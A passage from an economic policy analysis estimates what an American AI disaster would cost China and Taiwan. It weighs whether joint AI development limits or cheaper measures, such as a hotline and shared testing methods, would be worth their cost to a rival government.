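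In the 20 percent disaster the elasticity matters far more. If it were 0.03 instead of 0.2, losing a fifth of its American supplies would reduce China's output by about 9 percent, and its net loss would rise from 2.3 to about 11 percent, which is comparable in scale to the American loss. An elasticity that low seems unlikely to last, because China buys a lot of soybeans, gas and other goods from the United States that other countries also sell, and American rules already keep many of the hardest-to-replace products out of China. But the elasticity could be very low for a few months after a sudden disaster, before buyers found other suppliers.

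The third test depends most on *w*, which no economic data can determine. If *w* is 0.1, all four worked results count as a loss for the rival, and if it is 0.2, all four count as a gain.

### Why a large loss may not change a rival's policy

A net loss of $145 billion is about as large as Kuwait's yearly output, but China's government could still find it easy to tolerate. The IMF expects China's economy to grow by 4.5 percent in 2026, according to Emirates 24/7's *IMF upgrades global growth outlook as AI boom offsets energy shock* (2026), so the loss equals less than two months of growth. China's growth was already half a point lower than in 2025 and still met the government's target. For the United States, which the IMF expects to grow by 2.3 percent, a loss of 0.7 percent equals about three and a half months of growth.

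A government also pays for precautions every year, but it suffers the loss only if the disaster happens. Suppose joint limits on AI development would cost China 0.1 percent of its output, or about $21 billion a year. If their only benefit were to avoid spillover from the smaller American disaster, the limits would be worth their cost only if they cut its yearly probability by at least about 15 percentage points. For the larger disaster, 4 points would be enough. Few governments would believe the risk is high enough to be cut by either amount.

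Cheaper measures are much easier to justify. A hotline and an exchange of testing methods that cost China $20 million a year would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly probability of the smaller disaster by about 0.014 percentage points, or one chance in 7,000. Spillover alone therefore gives a rival good reason to share safety methods but little reason to slow its own AI companies.

China has a stronger reason to adopt the limits because of the danger of a disaster at home. A Chinese disaster of the same size would cost China $1.1 trillion, more than seven times its loss from an American one, so the same limits would be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly probability of a Chinese disaster by 2 percentage points. Taiwan would lose 3 percent of its income from the smaller American disaster, so it could justify spending 0.1 percent of its income on limits that reduced the American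 risk by about 3 percentage points. But Taiwan can't regulate the companies in the United States that would have to accept those limits.
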